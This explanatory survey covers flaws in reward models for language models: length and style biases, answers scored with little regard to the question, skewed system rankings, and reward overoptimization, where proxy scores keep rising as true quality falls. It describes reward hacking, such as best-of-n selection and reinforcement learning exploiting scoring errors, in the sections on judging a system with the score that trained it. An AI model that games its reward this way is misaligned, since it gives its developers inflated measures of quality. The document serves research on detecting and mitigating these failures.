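An example from *RM-Bench* asks about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three answers:

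| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Short and true: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Short and false: the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | 4.47 |
| Longer and false: the second answer plus a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

Because each answer changes one thing, the table separates the two effects. The error costs 0.01 and the extra clause adds 0.19, so the polished false answer beats the short true one by 0.18. A threshold of 4.5 would accept only the longest answer. (The error is a subtle one. Physicists do describe the cat as entangled with the atom that decides its fate, although superposition is the standard answer.)

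A short true answer can also score well above a long false one. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two answers to a question about what mitochondria do in a cell. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave 1.23 to a short, correct answer about producing energy and −0.92 to a long, technical one that wrongly described making proteins. As Huo and colleagues point out, these two scores don't show whether the first answer scored higher because it was correct or because it was short. To find out, they would also need scores for a short false answer and a long true one.

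When a reward model generates an explanation for its choice, the explanation offers some evidence of why it chose that answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such explanations with human critiques of the same answers and found that, even for leading models, about 20% to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed explanation. The test measured similarity to the human critique, so some of the explanations it counted as flawed may have been valid but different. In one example, the reward model chose between two answers about the French Revolution. Its explanation described both as factually correct and favored the better structured one. The human critic had rejected the other answer for its inaccuracies. The example shows that a model can choose the more accurate answer without detecting the errors in the other, and such a model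 would choose wrongly if the inaccurate answer had the better structure.

### Swapping or removing the question

A reward model's score for an answer could also depend little on the question. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on QRM-Llama3-8B in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They took pairs of answers from the model's training data and replaced the question with others from the same dataset. The margins between the paired answers' scores stayed centred on their original values.

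They divide each margin into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the two answers, and a prompt-related part, which depends on the question too. The prompt-free part is the amount that, once subtracted, leaves the model with no preference on average across questions:

average over questions of σ(margin − prompt-free part) = 1/2

The average gives more weight to questions that could plausibly have produced those answers. Suppose the margin is 3 for the original question and 1 for an equally plausible second question. The prompt-free part is 2, because subtracting 2 from each margin leaves 1 and −1, and σ(1) and σ(−1) average to 1/2. The prompt-related part for the original question is the remaining 1.

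A large prompt-free part isn't necessarily a fault. If one answer is clear and the other is garbled, the clear one should win whatever the question. When a random question makes both answers irrelevant, the writing may be almost all that is left to compare. A better test uses questions that ought to reverse the preference.

Mao and colleagues built training data from Reddit preference pairs. They copied half of the pairs, added an instruction to each copy to make the answer as long or as short as possible, and reversed the label so that the previously rejected answer won. A model that took account of the question could learn from both versions, but ordinary training on the mixed data lowered average RewardBench accuracy from 52.0% to 46.4%, because a small reward model learned mostly the length rule in the copies. Postponing pairs with a large prompt-free margin during training brought accuracy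 back to 51.6%. On ordinary preference data, the same change raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 72% to 82%.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models with the question removed. These models were trained on correctness labels for maths solutions, not on preference pairs. When one of them selected from 16 solutions to each problem, its selections were correct 66.5% of the time with the question and 66.1% without it, averaged across four sets of problems. Without selection, the language model's solutions were correct 64.4% of the time.

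This result suggests that the question is often redundant, at least for maths, because a worked solution usually reveals what the problem was. The researchers instead take it as a sign that reward models check whether a solution is coherent and pay little attention to the problem. But replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores more than deleting the question did, so the model must have been comparing the question with the solution.

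### Telling a preference from an error

People want some of these features. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people usually prefer more detailed answers, which are also longer. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, and needless hedging can make it less useful. A reward model that learns to predict people's choices should learn these preferences, so a change in score after a rewrite is not necessarily an error.

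If the more detailed answer in every preference pair is also the longer one, a model that rewards detail and a model that rewards length fit the choices equally well. Lamparth and colleagues explain that telling the two apart requires evidence beyond the pairs, such as experiments that change one feature, or verified labels.

The most direct experiment would be to show people the same rewritten pairs and ask which version they prefer. Suppose 60% choose the longer version when the content is the same. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a score margin of about 0.4. If the reward model scores the longer version 1.5 higher, the remaining 1.1 is error. Many readers might dislike a 477-word solution to a grade-school problem, but Fein and colleagues didn't collect such choices, so their results don't show whether the newer models penalize long solutions more than people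 would.

Verified labels can establish an error without relying on anyone's preferences. Fein and colleagues accept that a reward model's scores may depend on length, as long as length doesn't make a wrong answer beat a right one. By that standard, the drop in the Ai2 model's accuracy from 81% to 56% is an error for anyone who wants correct answers, even if some people would have made the same choices.

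Researchers can also vary what the user asks for or what the raters know. A preference for detail should disappear when the user asks for the shortest possible answer, so a model that still favours the longer one has learned to reward length itself. To test the effect of confidence, researchers could have raters choose between a confident wrong answer and a hedged correct one, then tell them which is correct and ask again. If most raters switch to the correct answer, they first chose the other because they didn't know it was wrong. A reward model that predicted their first choice therefore misjudged which answer was better.

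## Ranking AI systems by their average score

To compare AI systems with a reward model, a developer gives every system the same questions, scores all the answers and averages each system's scores. Pairwise training doesn't put scores from different questions on a common scale. The comparison can still be sound, because a constant added to every score on one question shifts all the systems' averages equally.

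### When the constant cancels

With *K* questions, the difference between the averages of systems S and T is:

average for S − average for T = (1/K) × Σ [r(x, S's answer) − r(x, T's answer)]

Each bracket contains two answers to the same question, so anything the reward model adds to both scores cancels. Suppose System 1 wrote the better answers to questions A and B in the earlier example (2.0 and −0.5) and System 2 wrote the worse ones (1.0 and −1.5):

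| Questions answered | Scores | System 1's average | System 2's average | System 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems answer A and B | Original | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.0 |
| Both systems answer A and B | After adding 4 to B | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| System 1 answers only B, System 2 only A | Original | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| System 1 answers only B, System 2 only A | After adding 4 to B | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

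When systems answer different questions, the constant in each question's scores can determine which system ranks higher. The same problem arises to a lesser degree when one system times out on some questions, or when a developer compares this month's average with last month's on a new set of questions. Meta attributed falling scores on newer prompts to the prompts being harder, but lower constants could have caused the same fall.

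The ranking can also depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose System 1 scores 1, 1 and −5 on three questions and System 2 scores 0 on all of them. System 2 has the higher mean (0 against −1), but System 1 wins two of the three questions and has the higher median (1 against 0). Adding −10 to both systems' scores on the first question and 10 on the second doesn't change the difference in means or the win rate, but System 1's median drops to −5 while System 2's stays at 0. The median of raw scores is therefore a poor way to rank systems.

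### Agreement with human rankings

Averaging also removes a lot of noise, so a reward model that is mediocre at judging single answers can still rank systems well. Suppose one system's answers score 0.2 higher on average than another's, and each system's scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The better system scores higher on a single question only 56% of the time, but it has the higher average over 500 questions more than 99.9% of the time.

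Ranking systems by their average score works only if the reward model's errors are spread evenly across them. If the reward model adds 0.3 to the score of every answer from the weaker system, that system can finish first however many questions the developer uses. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and tests how much it matters in practice. It uses eight reward models and ten LLM judges to score answers from 63 systems to the same 500 questions, then compares the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes.

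The best reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with the human ranking, so it put about 91% of pairs of systems in the same order as the voters did. ArmoRM reached 0.80 and a Skywork model 0.79. All three rankings used simple averages. The best LLM judge, with 72 billion parameters, reached 0.83. These are good results for small reward models, although a field of 63 systems includes many pairs that are easy to order. Models with higher accuracy on RewardBench did not always rank the systems better.

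### CHARM and the overvalued systems

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, looked for systems whose average scores are too high. They used five reward models to score 24 systems' answers to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval, a public test of chatbots, and compared the averages with the systems' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena. Elo ratings come from chess and predict how often one player beats another:

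expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's Elo − system's Elo) / 400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with 174 Elo points equal to a score margin of 1.0.

Average scores rose with Elo for all five reward models, but some systems scored much higher than their Elo ratings would suggest. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model that sometimes outscored much stronger ones. Like the other overvalued systems, it had gone through preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 systems in AlpacaEval, small models trained this way again ranked surprisingly high, although many of the 228 have no Elo rating for comparison.

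To measure the problem, they defined a mismatch degree between a system and a reference system:

mismatch = |P_scores − P_Elo| / max(P_Elo, 1 − P_Elo)

P_Elo is the win rate that the Elo ratings predict. P_scores is the win rate implied by the reward model's scores. The researchers calculate it by converting each score margin into a probability and averaging over the questions. The denominator is the largest possible gap between the two win rates, so the mismatch runs from 0 to 1. Against GPT-4o-mini, the Gemma model's Elo rating predicts a win rate of 42%. The Skywork reward model had a mismatch of 0.639, so its scores implied a win rate of about 79% for Gemma.

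The measure has two weaknesses. A reward model that ranks two systems correctly but exaggerates the gap between them still gets a mismatch above zero. The Elo ratings also reflect the tastes and questions of Chatbot Arena's visitors, so "overvalued" means overvalued compared with their votes.

The correction starts with 20,000 prompts, which both the overvalued system and the reference system answer. The reward model scores the answers, and the researchers look for a single offset Δ that brings the win rate into line with Elo:

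average of σ(overvalued system's score + Δ − reference system's score) ≈ P_Elo

If all the margins were equal, moving the win rate from 79% to 42% would take an offset of about −1.65. The researchers add the offset to the overvalued system's scores, label the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and train the reward model on these new pairs. The method needs no new human labels, because the Elo ratings already summarize many votes.

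For comparison, they also trained each reward model on pairs labelled without the offset. The table gives average accuracy on RM-Bench:

| Reward model | Mismatch before | Original accuracy | Trained without offset | Trained with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
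| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

The gains are small, and for RM-Mistral-7B the extra training explains all of the improvement in this average. Accuracy on chat questions rose more, from 68.7% to 73.9% for Skywork. The corrected Skywork model also chose slightly better training pairs for another language model. That language model followed 72.1% of the instructions in IFEval on the lenient check before training, 72.3% after training on the original Skywork model's choices, and 74.5% after training on the corrected model's choices.

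Skywork's mismatch on the Gemma pair, which matters more for ranking AI systems, fell from 0.639 to 0.03. This result is partly circular because the offset was chosen to close that gap. The corrected win rates were also closer to the Elo predictions for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and mistral-large-2402, which is better evidence because neither system was used in the correction. Training directly on about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes worked much worse, lowering the mismatch only to 0.459 and cutting RM-Bench accuracy to 60.4%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the votes containing too few comparisons with the overvalued systems.

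A single offset penalizes a system's excellent answers as much as those with inflated scores. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones. Afterwards they appeared 0.6 times as often, so the new labels may have replaced one bias with its opposite. The mismatch also varied by category, from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions. Using a separate offset for each category raised RM-Bench accuracy from 71.4% to 72.3%.

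### Metrics and the models they resemble

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that every reference-free metric is equivalent to a text generator, since anyone can search for the output that scores highest for a given input. That generator is the best possible system under the metric. Other systems score well by resembling it, and a system that writes better text loses points for differing from it.

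Simple searches found outputs that beat every competing system's score on two translation metrics, Prism-src and COMET-QE, and one summarization metric, QuestEval. For translation from German to English, the candidates with the highest COMET-QE scores beat the best competition entry by 38% on that metric. Yet metrics that use references rated many of the outputs from these searches as average or worse. In one example, a German sentence says that a man has a bad hangover, or "Kater", a word that also means tomcat. Prism-src gave a translation about a "powerful cat" a much better score than the correct one.

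Deutsch and colleagues then measured how similar each system's output was to the output that the metric scored highest. Across systems, this similarity had an average correlation of 0.95 with Prism-src scores, 0.92 with COMET-QE scores and 0.88 with QuestEval scores. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics only as diagnostic tools, not to measure progress on a task, and spending money on human-written references instead.

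The argument does not fully support the advice. Any standard, including a careful person's judgement, has a highest-scoring answer, so the advice depends on how bad the highest-scoring answers are. The experiments show that these answers can be bad, but used other automatic metrics instead of human ratings. Deutsch and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier work by Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that the bias harmed Prism-src's ranking of systems.

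The tests covered only translation and summarization, and none of the three metrics was a reward model trained on preference pairs. COMET-QE is the closest, because it was trained on human ratings of translations. It was less biased against human-written text than the other two.

Newer evidence suggests that preference-trained reward models have a weaker form of the same bias. In a test with eight models and 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly but statistically significantly favoured answers from the language model they were built on. Being related to the favoured model can't fully explain such preferences, since all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested favoured answers typical of one Qwen model, and some of the five had no connection with Qwen. The *JuStRank* correlations would be hard to explain if the bias were severe. A slight bias is unlikely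 to reorder systems that differ clearly in quality, but it could easily decide the order of systems that are close in quality.

### Judging a system with the score that trained it

The problem is much worse when a system has been optimized to raise the score used to judge it. In an ordinary system, scoring errors average out over many questions, but optimization favors answers whose errors raise their scores. In the extreme case where a reward model's scores are random numbers, picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers to each question (best-of-n selection) would raise a system's average by about 2.3 standard deviations without making its answers any better.

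With a more useful reward model, part of the gain is real. If the score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell-shaped distributions, then:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When true quality and scoring error have equal variances, an answer chosen for scoring 2 points above average can be expected to be only 1 point better than average. So a system trained on the score gets credit for twice its real improvement, while a system improved in another way doesn't.

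*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimized more strongly against a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

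At first both scores rose. Later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold gain = d × (α − β × d), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the system's usual output, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also fit a later test with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training pairs reduced the decline after the peak.

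Random error alone can't explain the fall, because under the formula for expected quality, a higher score always means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The gold score also came from a model, so the experiment doesn't measure any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

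*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can also rise steadily or fall from the start, depending on the conditions.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They selected from as many as 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold score each proxy achieved. This peak grew roughly with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fit the smallest proxy's results almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish sharply. Collecting more preference pairs is therefore a slow way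 to make a reward model safe to optimize against.

The same divergence occurs when the training score comes from written criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run on medical questions in which the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72%. Ranking the saved versions by training score would have put the version from step 600 above the better one from step 240.

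### Safeguards

As a precaution, developers usually evaluate a system with a reward model that was not used to train it. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the training and evaluation models' scores as a measure of overoptimization. A widening gap is a useful warning, but a constant gap is less informative, because reward models with similar training data can share errors. Using an evaluation model built on a different language model and trained on different preferences helps reduce this risk. For training, by contrast, Malik and colleagues recommend a reward model from the same family as the system. Developers also need to avoid choosing between versions of a system by the evaluation score too often, since that gradually optimizes the system for that score too.

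Human ratings are the only direct check on whether the scores still match what people want. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using human judgements that played no part in training, along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Developers need to repeat the ratings because each new training method can produce a new kind of system that the reward model scores too highly.

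Comparing two systems may not take many votes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, studied 4,000 human votes on pairs of answers from nine systems. For 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human favourite, a sample of 50 votes or fewer was enough to identify the favourite at least 95% of the time. More closely matched systems would need more votes.

Reporting several metrics can expose a bad one. Han and Kim had five LLM judges repeat the human comparisons, and the Kendall correlation between a judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. A developer who used only the worst judge would have had little reason to suspect it. But a majority vote of all five had a correlation of 0.78, lower than either of the two best judges had alone. Requiring two judges from different companies to agree made conclusions more reliable, but only by filtering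 out the worst judge's mistakes. Any pair that included that judge reached a conclusion on just 35% of the comparisons.

These were LLM judges, but reward models can also share an error. Four of the five reward models in *CHARM* had a mismatch above 0.5 on the same two systems, so averaging their scores would still have overvalued the Gemma model.
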